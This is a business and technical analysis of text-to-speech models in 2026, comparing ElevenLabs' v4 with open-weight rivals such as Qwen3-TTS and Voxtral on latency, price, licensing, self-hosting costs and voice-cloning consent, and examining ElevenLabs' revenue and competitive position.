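The three ElevenLabs inference times can be compared with one another, as can the six Coval results and the three sets of figures for Qwen3-TTS. Voxtral's 70 ms and Qwen3-TTS's 97 ms cannot be compared with each other, because Voxtral may have run on a faster chip. Neither figure can be compared with Coval's 185 ms for Flash, because the open models' figures exclude network delay.

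A few comparisons are still valid despite the difference in method because the gap is so large. Mistral's hosted service takes more than four times as long to start speaking as Flash did in Coval's test, and no plausible difference in network distance would explain that.

### Independent tests that include v4

Artificial Analysis also measures how long speech services take to produce the first audible sound. It sends the complete text, so the result excludes the wait for a language model. If the first audio arrives after 100 ms and opens with 250 ms of silence, the result is 350 ms. The threshold for audible sound is −40 decibels relative to full scale, or 1% of the maximum amplitude. Coval uses the same 1% threshold after adjusting the volume, so the two testers largely agree on when speech begins.

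Coval's headline figure is a median, while Artificial Analysis averages all requests from the past seven days, with 12 scored prompts a day. If 11 requests take 200 ms and one takes 2,000 ms, the median is 200 ms and the average is 350 ms. A service with occasional long delays therefore looks worse on Artificial Analysis' test. For a service that can't stream, the measured time lasts until the whole clip has arrived.

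By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* included both v4 and v4 Turbo in this test. Artificial Analysis had timed most other models on all of the previous seven days but the two ElevenLabs models on only four, so their averages each came from about 48 requests instead of 84. That many requests are enough to show whether v4 Turbo takes 150 ms or 300 ms, but not to separate it from a rival whose average differs by 10 ms.

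tts-bench is more useful to developers who plan to run an open model themselves. It times downloadable models on a Windows machine with an Nvidia 5090 card, a Linux machine with an older 3090, and a Mac with an M4 chip. It also separates cold starts, in which the program must load the model before it can speak, from warm ones. The difference matters to a small company whose server is idle for much of the day. A separate board for hosted services also lists their time to first speech.

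### When extra speed stops helping

A 2009 study by Stivers and colleagues, cited by Gradium, found that the gap between speakers in conversation averaged 208 ms across ten languages. Callers expect similar timing from an agent, so a long gap can sound like hesitation or a dropped line.

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 Turbo can respond faster than the average human pause of 208 ms. Its inference does take less time than that, but the caller also waits for the language model. Gemma takes 354 ms to produce a first sentence, so even a speech model with no delay would leave a gap longer than the human average. Adding Flash's 185 ms for speech brings the total to 539 ms, not counting the time the agent takes to decide that the caller has finished.

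With GPT-5.5, the same sum comes to 1,589 ms. Cutting the speech delay from 185 ms to 150 ms would reduce that by about 2%, which few callers would notice, while switching to Gemma would save more than a second. A buyer with a slow language model would gain more by speeding that up first. The player's buffer is also easy to shorten, and its common setting of 500 ms is longer than the 389 ms gap between the fastest and slowest medians on Coval's board (51 and 440 ms).

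Once the speech delay is down to about 200 ms, consistency probably matters more than a lower median. On Coval's board, half of Flash's replies started between 174 and 199 ms, and 95% started within 225 ms. For Sonic 3.6, the middle half ranged from 380 to 551 ms, and one reply in 20 took longer than 696 ms, so a customer would hear an average of one such delay in a call with 20 replies.

Some customers would also benefit from trading speed for a better voice. Eleven v3 Conversational started 135 ms later than Flash in Coval's test, but its August arena score was 139 points higher, so listeners should prefer its voice about 69% of the time. A company could use time saved on inference to let the model read a few more words before it speaks, which should improve intonation.

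Generation speed after the first sound matters even less to a caller. Artificial Analysis assumes that people speak about 825 characters a minute, or 14 a second. The fastest service on its November page, Amazon's Polly Neural, generates 1,148 characters a second. That saves time for a publisher converting a back catalogue, but a caller still hears the speech at a normal pace.

Open-weight models have an advantage because customers can choose where to run them. ElevenLabs serves most customers from the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. A bank in Johannesburg could run Qwen3-TTS in the same building as its language model and remove most of the network delay between them. But it would need enough chips for its busiest hour, because the 97 ms delay is for a single caller and triples with six callers on the same hardware.

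## Prices, licences and the cost of running an open model

When Eleven v4 came out on 28 September 2026, ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, announced two-week introductory prices of $22 per million characters for v4 and $11 for v4 Turbo. By mid-November the company was charging $80 and $40, according to its *Flexible pricing for your needs*. ElevenLabs counts 1,000 characters as about a minute of speech, so v4 costs roughly 8 cents a minute and Turbo 4 cents.

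The August prices in the table come from Artificial Analysis. The November column covers only ElevenLabs' models.

| Model | Price per million characters, 2 August 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | Not yet on sale | $80 |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | Not yet on sale | $40 |
| Eleven v3 | $100 | $80 |
| Eleven Multilingual v2 | $100 | $80 |
| Eleven Flash v2.5 | $50 | $40 |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | $100 | – |
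| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | $49 | – |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | $27.60 | – |
| Inworld Realtime TTS-2 | $20.80 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $18.30 | – |
| Voxtral TTS | $16 | – |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | $15 | – |
| Simba 3.2 | $10 | – |
| Kokoro 82M | $0.65 | – |

ElevenLabs cut the prices of its older models by a fifth between August and November. It had already made at least one larger cut. ElevenLabs' *We've lowered API agents pricing and introduced pay as you go* gives the example of a price falling from $0.11 to $0.05 per 1,000 units of text.

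ElevenLabs is expensive. The nine models that ranked above Eleven v3 in August all cost less than v3, and their median price was $26. At $80, v4 costs about three times that median and eight times as much as Simba 3.2. Alibaba's price of $27.60 is probably out of date, because the company cut its hosted prices by up to 95% in September.

The price difference matters more to a call centre than to an audiobook publisher. A ten-hour audiobook has about 600,000 characters, so generating it once costs $48 with v4 and $6 with Simba 3.2. The $42 saving is probably less than the publisher pays someone to check the recording. A call centre whose agents speak for 300,000 minutes a month would pay $12,000 a month for v4 Turbo and $3,000 for Simba.

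Subscribing to ElevenLabs doesn't lower the price per character. The $22 plan includes 275,000 characters of v4 and the $990 plan 12.375 million, and both work out at $80 per million, the same rate as without a subscription. Someone who needs only 100,000 characters a month would therefore pay $8 without one. Larger plans allow more simultaneous calls, up to 40 compared with 4 without a plan. Very large customers negotiate their own contracts, and ElevenLabs' *We've reduced our costs, and we're sharing the savings with you* confirms that some of these include volume discounts. ElevenLabs also offers startups a grant of 33 million characters over 12 months, worth $2,640 at v4's price.

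### What the licences permit

Qwen3-TTS is released under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model or a product built on it. Anyone who distributes copies must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. Alibaba can't revoke these rights for users who follow the terms. The licence gives no warranty, so a pharmacy can't expect Alibaba to pay if the model misreads a dose on its phone line.

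Mistral released the Voxtral TTS weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use and requires users to credit Mistral. The restriction depends more on the purpose than on the kind of user, so a university would need Mistral's agreement to use the weights for an audio course that it sells. Mistral advertised Voxtral TTS to "enterprises looking to own their voice AI stack", but those enterprises would have to negotiate with Mistral to use the weights commercially.

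Fish Audio's terms are similar. According to Fish Audio's *S2 Pro*, research and non-commercial use are free, but commercial use requires a separate licence from the company. The licence, which Fish Audio (2026) last updated on 7 March, also covers derivative works, so a business can't avoid the restriction by training the model further.

Kokoro appears to be free for commercial use. Spokes Wiki's *Fish Audio S2 Pro* groups it with models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, both of which allow commercial use. The wiki is a secondary source, so a company should read the licence supplied with the weights before building a product on them.

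A business that wants to use a model's weights commercially without negotiating a licence has to give up some quality. S2 Pro and Voxtral TTS were two of the three highest-ranked open-weight models in August, and both restrict commercial use. Among models that don't, Kokoro was 68 points behind S2 Pro in the Speech Arena, which means listeners would prefer S2 Pro about 60% of the time. Qwen3-TTS was much further behind, although it did better in other listening tests.

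A permissive licence can lower prices even for customers who never download the model, because any hosting company can offer it and compete on price. Hosted Kokoro costs $0.65 per million characters, about a sixtieth of what ElevenLabs charges for Flash v2.5. Listeners would prefer Flash to Kokoro only about 54% of the time.

### Hardware and the cost of computing

vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running Voxtral TTS, recommends a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory. In its reference run on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, the model used about 20.5 GB at start-up. Mistral's weights file is only 8 GB, so much of the rest is presumably working space for requests in progress.

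Mistral's own tests used an H200, which has 141 GB. At the peak rate it reported, 1,431 characters a second, a million characters take 699 seconds, or 0.194 hours. The computing cost is

cost per million characters = hourly rent × 0.194 / share of capacity in use

Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists the company's own on-demand rate as $4.59 an hour. At that price, a fully used chip would produce a million characters for $0.89. At 10% use, the customer pays for ten hours for every hour of work, so the cost rises to $8.91.

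| H200 rent per hour | Terms | Cost per million at full use | Cost per million at 10% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.29 | Jarvislabs, interruptible | $0.44 | $4.45 |
| $4.59 | Jarvislabs, on demand | $0.89 | $8.91 |
| $6.88 | Implied market price, 28 November | $1.34 | $13.36 |
| $10.60 | AWS or Azure, minimum of eight chips | $2.06 | $20.58 |

Mistral's licence bars a business from running Voxtral TTS this way without an agreement, and any fee for that agreement would be on top of these figures.

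Rents vary widely because the market is unsettled. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the implied price of $6.88, up 14.7% in a week. A company that rents chips takes on the risk of such changes, whereas an API customer pays the listed price until the provider changes it. The cheapest rate is for interruptible chips, which the provider can reclaim at any time. That is tolerable for audiobook production but not for live phone calls.

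Ten per cent is a realistic level of use for a phone service. A support line open 40 hours a week is closed 76% of the time, and it needs spare capacity for its busiest moments when it is open. At that level of use, computing would cost a company less than the $16 Mistral charges at Jarvislabs' on-demand rate, but more at AWS's rate.

Qwen3-TTS is more relevant to most businesses because its licence allows commercial use. With six simultaneous requests, Alibaba measured a real-time factor of 0.463 for the 12Hz 1.7B model. The chip therefore produced about 13 seconds of speech, or roughly 180 characters of text, every second. At that rate, a million characters take about an hour and a half, which would cost about $7 on an H200 at $4.59 an hour or $0.70 on a gaming card at $0.46 an hour. Alibaba didn't name its hardware, so the true cost could be near either figure. Six requests may also leave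 a large chip partly idle, in which case an H200 handling more requests at once would cost much less than $7 per million characters.

### How much speech makes self-hosting worthwhile

The cost of computing leaves out people and spare equipment. Suppose a company runs its phone agents on Voxtral TTS, with Mistral's agreement and no licence fee. It rents one H200 for the work and a second in case the first fails, at $3,351 a month each. It also needs a quarter of an engineer's time, at a total employment cost of $180,000 a year, and spends $500 a month on monitoring and storage. These last two figures are assumptions, and many companies would spend more. The monthly total is

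2 × $3,351 + $3,750 + $500 = $10,952

Self-hosting becomes cheaper than an API when

characters per month, in millions = monthly cost / API price per million

Compared with Mistral's own API at $16 per million characters, self-hosting breaks even at about 684 million characters a month, or 11,400 hours of speech. If traffic in the busiest hour reaches four times the average, a company at that volume needs 1,042 characters a second, which one H200 can supply. But callers would wait longer for the first sound, since Mistral reached its peak rate with 32 requests sharing the chip.

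Smaller cards could lower the threshold considerably. Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental* (2026), a tracker that earns commission from some of the companies it lists, showed an RTX 4090 at about $0.46 an hour on 3 December. Individual listings may be unreliable, as the same tracker showed an H200 at $0.50, 86% below its usual price. Memory speed often limits models of this kind, and an H200 reads its memory almost five times as fast as a 4090. If a 4090 produced a fifth as much speech, or 286 characters a second, the break-even volumes would be as follows.

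| API replaced | Price per million | Break-even per month, H200s | Break-even per month, RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | $80 | 137 million characters | 62 million characters |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | $40 | 274 million | 123 million |
| Voxtral TTS | $16 | 684 million | 329 million |
| Simba 3.2 | $10 | 1,430 million | 559 million |

The figures include a spare card and assume that the busiest hour has four times the average load. With those allowances, the company would need a third H200 before it broke even against Simba 3.2, which is why that threshold is so high. With 4090s, the chips are a minor expense. In the comparison with Mistral's API, the company would rent three cards for about $1,000 a month and spend more than four times as much on the engineer and monitoring.

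Companies that generate hundreds of millions of characters of speech a month are also the most likely to get a discount. If ElevenLabs halved Turbo's price for such a customer, the break-even volume for hosting on H200s would double to 548 million characters a month. To save money by hosting Voxtral TTS instead of paying for Simba 3.2, a company would need well over half a billion characters a month, even with cheap cards. The August arena scores also imply that listeners would prefer Simba to Voxtral about 71% of the time.

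Self-hosting is easier to justify for work that can wait. An audiobook publisher can rent a chip for a few minutes, needs no spare and pays for almost no idle time. At Voxtral's peak rate, a ten-hour book would take about seven minutes to generate and cost $0.53 in computing. If an engineer spent one day a month on the system, at about $720, self-hosting would become cheaper than v4 at about 15 books a month and cheaper than Mistral's API at nearly 80.

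Buying chips saves money only with steady, long-term use. Jarvislabs estimates that an H200 costs $30,000 to $40,000, about as much as renting one on demand for a year. The buyer also has to pay for a server, electricity and cooling, and the chip loses value as newer ones come out. AWS, Azure and Oracle rent H200s only in groups of eight. A bank whose rules required one of those services would pay almost $62,000 a month, at $10.60 per chip per hour, even if it needed only one chip. It would do better to rent a smaller type of card.

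### Speech that has to stay inside the company

Some organisations have reasons other than price to run a model themselves. A hospital's appointment calls, for example, contain names and sometimes diagnoses, and its rules may forbid sending them to an outside service. With Qwen3-TTS, the text and audio can stay on a computer in the hospital, and the hospital doesn't need a contract with a speech company.

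ElevenLabs also competes for these customers. Its *Private deployments* describes a version of the service that runs inside a customer's own Amazon or Google cloud account, with a Microsoft version planned for late 2026. Text, audio and transcripts never leave the customer's network. Prospective customers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the full documentation.

The main drawback is the limited choice of models. In late November, ElevenLabs listed its v2 and v2.5 speech models for private customers, but not v3 or v4. A hospital that insisted on private deployment would therefore miss the expressive speech that ElevenLabs now advertises most. But two of the older models, Multilingual v2 and Flash v2.5, ranked above the free models Kokoro and Qwen3-TTS in the August arena. For ordinary English announcements, a hospital that can afford ElevenLabs' private service has little reason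 to expect a better voice from a permissively licensed model.

ElevenLabs' *Enterprise voice AI, deployed locally* describes two more options, both in early access when announced. One runs on servers in the customer's own building and suits government agencies that can't use a cloud service. The other runs offline on a device such as a car or a wearable. Both use models built for the purpose, so their quality may differ from the hosted versions. The server version needs confidential computing hardware, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it. This probably protects ElevenLabs' weights from the customer as well as the customer's data from intruders.

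### Adapting a model and leaving a supplier

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new recordings, for example to teach it a dialect. ElevenLabs supports this for its on-premises and on-device models and develops custom voices with the customer. A broadcaster without machine-learning staff might well prefer that arrangement. A broadcaster with such staff can fine-tune Qwen3-TTS without asking permission, then keep and sell the result. It can't fine-tune Voxtral TTS because the encoder is missing.

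Open weights also protect a customer against decisions by its supplier. ElevenLabs has cut its prices lately but could raise them, and anyone who budgeted for v4 at the launch offer saw the price more than triple. A supplier can also withdraw a model. Mistral has deprecated Voxtral TTS, so customers of the hosted version have to plan a move, while laboratories with a copy of the weights can keep running it.

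Self-hosting replaces this dependence with reliance on whoever fixes faults and keeps the software working on new chips. The model's maker may offer no improvements.

A customer can reduce its dependence on one provider without running a model itself. It can keep the original recordings of its chosen voice, get the speaker's permission to use them elsewhere, and have a second provider clone the same voice. It can also write its own software so that the speech model is easy to replace.

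### Consent for cloned voices

ElevenLabs' consent checks for voice cloning work because every recording has to pass through its servers. A hosted service can demand proof before it copies a voice, as Speechify does by asking the speaker to read out a phrase. It can also record who made each clone and close an account after a complaint. A determined impersonator can still lie or buy access to someone else's account, but each of these measures makes abuse slower and easier to trace.

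A developer can't enforce any of this on a model whose weights users can download. If Alibaba added a consent check or a watermark to the software for Qwen3-TTS, a user could delete that code.

A responsible company that hosts its own model has to build these safeguards itself. It might record each speaker's consent, use a speaker-recognition program to check that the same person made the consent and reference recordings, and log every clip. That work adds to the engineer's time in the break-even calculation, especially for an app whose customers upload their own voices.

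Private deployment also reduces ElevenLabs' oversight. The company says it can't access the data or logs of customers who run its models in their own cloud accounts. Hospitals want that privacy, but it also prevents ElevenLabs from monitoring those accounts for misuse. The company keeps some control over its on-premises and on-device models by helping to create the custom voices, which gives its staff a chance to ask whose voice they are copying.

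## What the competition has done to ElevenLabs' business

In 2026 ElevenLabs cut its prices, which suggests that it is under pressure from rivals. Its revenue roughly doubled that year, so customers still seem to think its products are worth paying for. Open-weight models may have contributed to the price cuts, but cheap closed models explain them better.

### The case for a squeeze

For two weeks after its launch, v4 cost $22 per million characters, whereas ElevenLabs had charged $100 for Eleven v3 in August. By then, free models were good enough for some of the work ElevenLabs sells. Kokoro was only slightly behind ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in the August arena, and the difference may not matter to a bus company that needs its stops read aloud.

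Rivals have also named ElevenLabs as their target. Mistral published listening tests comparing its model with ElevenLabs' models, and Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told VentureBeat that "we're faster and cheaper as well — and open source". He argued that companies should run and customise a speech model themselves, so that Mistral never sees their data. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs could start preparing for an IPO in 2028, its CEO says* (2026) reports that Bloomberg named Alibaba's open-source Qwen model as a competitor in November. The article also mentions Fish Audio.

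Of these three rivals, only Alibaba allows commercial use of its downloadable model without a separate agreement. Mistral and Alibaba have kept their newer speech models closed, so they now compete with ElevenLabs much as Google and Cartesia do.

### Growth in revenue and large customers

Technology companies often report annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is their current income from continuing customers expressed as a yearly rate. A company that earns $50 million a month from these customers has an ARR of $600 million, even if it earned far less over the past year.

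ElevenLabs announced in May that its annual recurring revenue had grown from $350 million to more than $500 million in the first four months of 2026. Dina's *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (2026) reports that a podcast host put the figure near $600 million in July while interviewing Mati Staniszewski on stage in Paris, and that Staniszewski did not dispute it. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg source who put it at $700 million in November. Sacra's *ElevenLabs*, an analyst's profile of the company, gives similar estimates.

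| Date | ARR | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $350 million | ElevenLabs |
| End of March 2026 | about $450 million | Sacra |
| End of April 2026 | over $500 million | ElevenLabs |
| June 2026 | $600 million | Sacra |
| November 2026 | $700 million | Bloomberg's source, in The Next Web |

Investors became more optimistic over the same period. They valued ElevenLabs at $11 billion in February, when Sequoia Capital led a $500 million funding round (Bloomberg, *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion*, 2026). In September, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that investors had bought $300 million of shares from its employees at a valuation of $22 billion. The valuation rose from about 31 times ARR to 37 times, and a deal at the $33 billion discussed in early talks reported in November would raise it to 47 times. These rising multiples suggest that investors don't expect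 free models to ruin the company's prices.

A valuation is only investors' forecast of how a company will do. The September buyers acquired about 1.4% of ElevenLabs from employees, so the company received none of the money. The Next Web suggests that Anthropic's record IPO, which had nothing to do with speech models, may have encouraged investors.

The customer mix is better evidence. When it announced a new finance chief in September, ElevenLabs (2026) said large organisations provided 55% of its revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. The totals suggest that departing small customers did not cause this rise. Staniszewski said in Paris that ARR grew from $200 million to $300 million in the last five months of 2025, so it was probably about $220 million in early September of that year. On that estimate, large organisations' spending grew from $88 million to $330 million in a year, and everyone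 else's from $132 million to $270 million. The second group's spending could hardly have doubled if many authors and small studios had left for free models.

Voice agent prices also showed little sign of falling, at least up to September. By then, ElevenLabs' agents were holding more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, and ARR from ElevenAgents had more than tripled, so revenue per conversation seems to have held steady.

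### What growth can hide

Revenue is price multiplied by volume, so it can rise even as competition lowers profit margins. Suppose the price of a model falls from $100 to $80 per million characters, computing costs stay at $30 per million, and customers buy 40% more. Revenue rises by 12%, but gross profit, the money left after computing costs, doesn't change. Selling 1.4 million characters at a profit of $50 per million earns $70, the same as selling one million did before the price cut.

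The $30 is an assumption, because ElevenLabs announces its revenue without its margins and Sacra doesn't estimate them. Lightspeed's *Investing in ElevenLabs* (2026) credits the company with "one of the strongest financial profiles" Lightspeed has seen at this scale, but the piece announces Lightspeed's own investment and gives no margin.

Staff numbers give a rough indication of costs. When ARR was about $450 million, Staniszewski said on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe's John Collison, that ElevenLabs had 470 employees. By September it had 800 employees and an ARR of about $600 million, so ARR per employee had fallen from about $960,000 to $750,000. The company may have hired ahead of its growth, but it also sends engineers to work alongside large customers, which costs more than selling access to an API.

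Growth may also have slowed. By Sacra's figures, ARR rose by about $45 million a month in the first half of 2026 and by about $20 million a month from June to November. But ElevenLabs was still reporting $600 million in September. If that figure was up to date, the company then added $100 million in about two months, a faster rate than before. The published figures are too rounded to establish whether growth slowed, and they don't show ElevenLabs' share of the market. If its sales doubled while businesses tripled their spending on synthetic speech, its share would fall by a third.

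### What caused the price cuts

The launch offer is weak evidence that competition is pushing down ElevenLabs' prices, because it ended after two weeks. In mid-November, v4 cost $80 even though free models were still available.

Months before v4 came out, Staniszewski said on Cheeky Pint that ElevenLabs normally tries to offer new models "at cost" when they launch, even though they are more expensive to run than their predecessors. A low price persuades more people to try a model, which reveals both its faults and uses that the company hadn't thought of. He agreed with Collison that ElevenLabs expects greater usage later to make up for the low prices.

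Between August and November, ElevenLabs made a lasting cut of a fifth to the prices of v3, Multilingual v2 and Flash v2.5. The equal cut fits general price competition or a fall in ElevenLabs' own costs better than pressure from free models. Free models come closest in quality to Flash, the cheapest of the three, so if they had been the main cause, Flash's price should have fallen the most. The company titled one of its pricing notices *We've reduced our costs, and we're sharing the savings with you*.

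Closed models gave v3's customers a much easier way to save money than open-weight models did. All nine models that ranked above v3 in August were closed and cheaper than v3. A company that needed only English could switch to Simba 3.2 for a tenth of the price by changing some code, without running its own hardware. Alibaba also cut its hosted prices sharply just before v4's launch.

Cartesia's prices are further evidence of this. Sacra says ElevenLabs costs five times as much per minute as Cartesia, but the comparison is undated and probably old, since the same profile says that OpenAI has no dedicated voice product. In August, Flash v2.5 cost about the same as Cartesia's Sonic 3.5, and v4 Turbo now costs less than Sonic 3.5 did then. If Sacra's figure was once right, ElevenLabs has closed the price gap with a proprietary rival in voice agents, the market where ElevenLabs is growing fastest.

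ElevenLabs also cut its music API prices by up to 50% in May, which Sacra interprets as an attempt to attract more use. Its main competitors in music, Suno and Udio, also sell closed services, so ElevenLabs can make large price cuts without pressure from open-weight models.

Open models may still have affected ElevenLabs indirectly, because cheap hosted versions of Kokoro make it harder for every closed provider to justify a high price. If Speechify or Google set low prices partly for this reason, some of the pressure on ElevenLabs from closed models began with open ones. Price lists alone don't show how much of the pressure came from each.

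### Selling the whole voice agent

Staniszewski was preparing for cheaper speech models before Alibaba or Mistral released theirs. "Models will commoditize," he said at a London conference in 2025, meaning that buyers would see competing models as interchangeable. According to Air Street Press' *ElevenLabs and the voice frontier*, he wanted to build an ecosystem around the company's models before that happened. In September 2026, while announcing a new head of sales from OpenAI, ElevenLabs (2026) described powerful AI models in general as already "widely available" and said the next challenge was making them useful and trusted.

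ElevenLabs has responded to the competition mainly with ElevenAgents, its platform for building voice agents. A free text-to-speech model can replace only the voice in such an agent. An insurer's phone agent, for example, also needs a language model, transcription, access to policy records, a phone connection, safeguards and a way to check how calls went.

The possible saving is therefore small. Suppose a human agent costs 60 cents a minute and an automated one costs 18 cents, based on Sacra's estimate that automated agents are 70% cheaper. An automated agent that speaks for half the call uses about 2 cents of v4 Turbo per minute, so even a free speech model would cut its cost by only about 11%. The insurer would also have to pay to run that model itself.

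ElevenLabs also argues that the parts work better together. Staniszewski and Dabkowski criticise other agent builders who "stitch together models and software from different vendors", saying their customers can't refine the speech model for their own needs. This is a fair criticism of agents built on another company's closed model, but not of those built on Qwen3-TTS, whose weights customers can train further.

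The strategy also puts ElevenLabs in competition with some of its own customers, who build agents with its API. Those customers now have a reason to look for a speech supplier that doesn't sell agents, or for a model they can run themselves.

### The New York announcements

ElevenLabs extended this strategy at a summit in New York on 11 November. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) describes a planned service in which the company's researchers will help businesses fine-tune ElevenLabs' voice models and certain open-source language models. A business will supply data from its live calls and choose what to improve, such as customer satisfaction. Staniszewski compared this to giving each company its own system for reinforcement learning.

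Open models can therefore help ElevenLabs as well as threaten it. ElevenLabs pays AI laboratories to use their language models, and an open model that a customer has tuned could do some of the same work for less. Another new system, Interaction Engine, could save money in a similar way. It manages interruptions and turn-taking, and it can send simple requests, such as a question about opening hours, to a cheap language model and harder ones to an expensive model.

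Two further additions would make ElevenAgents harder to leave. Memory will record what returning customers have said, so if a customer mentions that he is moving, a phone company's agent can ask on a later call whether he wants to transfer his service. Routines will automate work around a call, such as reminding patients of appointments or updating records. A company could replace the voice fairly easily, but if it left the platform it would have to rebuild the routines and transfer the memories. Before signing up for fine-tuning, it should also ask whether it can keep the tuned model.

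ElevenLabs also announced a partner programme and a marketplace, both meant to expand its business with large companies. Most of the new agent features were still in preview in November, so they can't have caused the growth earlier in the year.

### Competing with the AI laboratories

Dina reports that when the host in Paris asked Staniszewski whether a voice start-up could outlast OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "It's the best time to be building." ElevenLabs has so far relied on specialising in audio. *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, from its investor Sequoia Capital, attributes the company's success to this focus while the large laboratories worked on many kinds of media at once. Google has since weakened that argument with Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which ranked above v3 in August at less than a fifth of the price.

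Staniszewski gave a more technical argument on Cheeky Pint. He said leading speech models have from a few billion to tens of billions of parameters and cost less to train than large language or video models. A specialist can therefore afford to compete with Google. But low training costs also help Mistral, Fish Audio and anyone else who wants to publish a rival model.

He attributes part of ElevenLabs' advantage to its data. Recorded speech is plentiful, but few recordings have notes on the speaker's emotion or accent, so the company trained its own staff to write them. These notes may help explain the expressive delivery of v3 and v4. Alibaba's results suggest that others can catch up on accuracy and likeness without that work, though Alibaba also trained on a very large collection of speech.

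The laboratories could do more damage by making separate speech models unnecessary. A speech-to-speech model takes in the caller's voice and produces a spoken reply without first converting the speech to text. Staniszewski expects such models to suit companion apps, where a quick reply matters more than avoiding an occasional mistake. He thinks businesses will prefer separate parts because they can check the text at each stage and change the language model. He also expects combined models to grow to tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. If businesses adopt them anyway, ElevenLabs will lose much of the cost advantage of training small models, and the laboratories already know how to build large ones.

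### Evidence from customers

Customers switching to rivals would be the most direct evidence of pressure, but companies tend to announce only the customers they win. ElevenLabs' named customers include Stripe, Klarna and Deutsche Telekom. On Cheeky Pint, Staniszewski said Deutsche Telekom began with marketing and podcasts, moved on to customer support and then planned an agent for its whole phone network, which shows how a platform can expand within one customer. But Deutsche Telekom and the Dutch telecoms company KPN, which also uses ElevenAgents, are both investors in ElevenLabs, so they had more than one reason to choose it.

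X Square Robot chose Qwen3-TTS for its robots, but it needed a Mandarin voice and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 had done badly in Chinese, so ElevenLabs may never have been a serious candidate. The download counts for Qwen3-TTS are also hard to interpret, because a developer who downloads a free model may never have paid for speech.

Sacra describes buyers who mix providers according to speed, cost and ease of use, which suggests a less visible form of switching. A call centre could keep v4 Turbo for complaints and use a cheaper model to read out opening hours. It would still count as an ElevenLabs customer but would spend less with the company. ElevenLabs' pay-as-you-go plans, which Stripe describes, make this easier because a customer can now move part of its traffic without cancelling a subscription. Makers of agent software that supports several speech providers could measure this switching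 by publishing each model's share of the minutes spoken.
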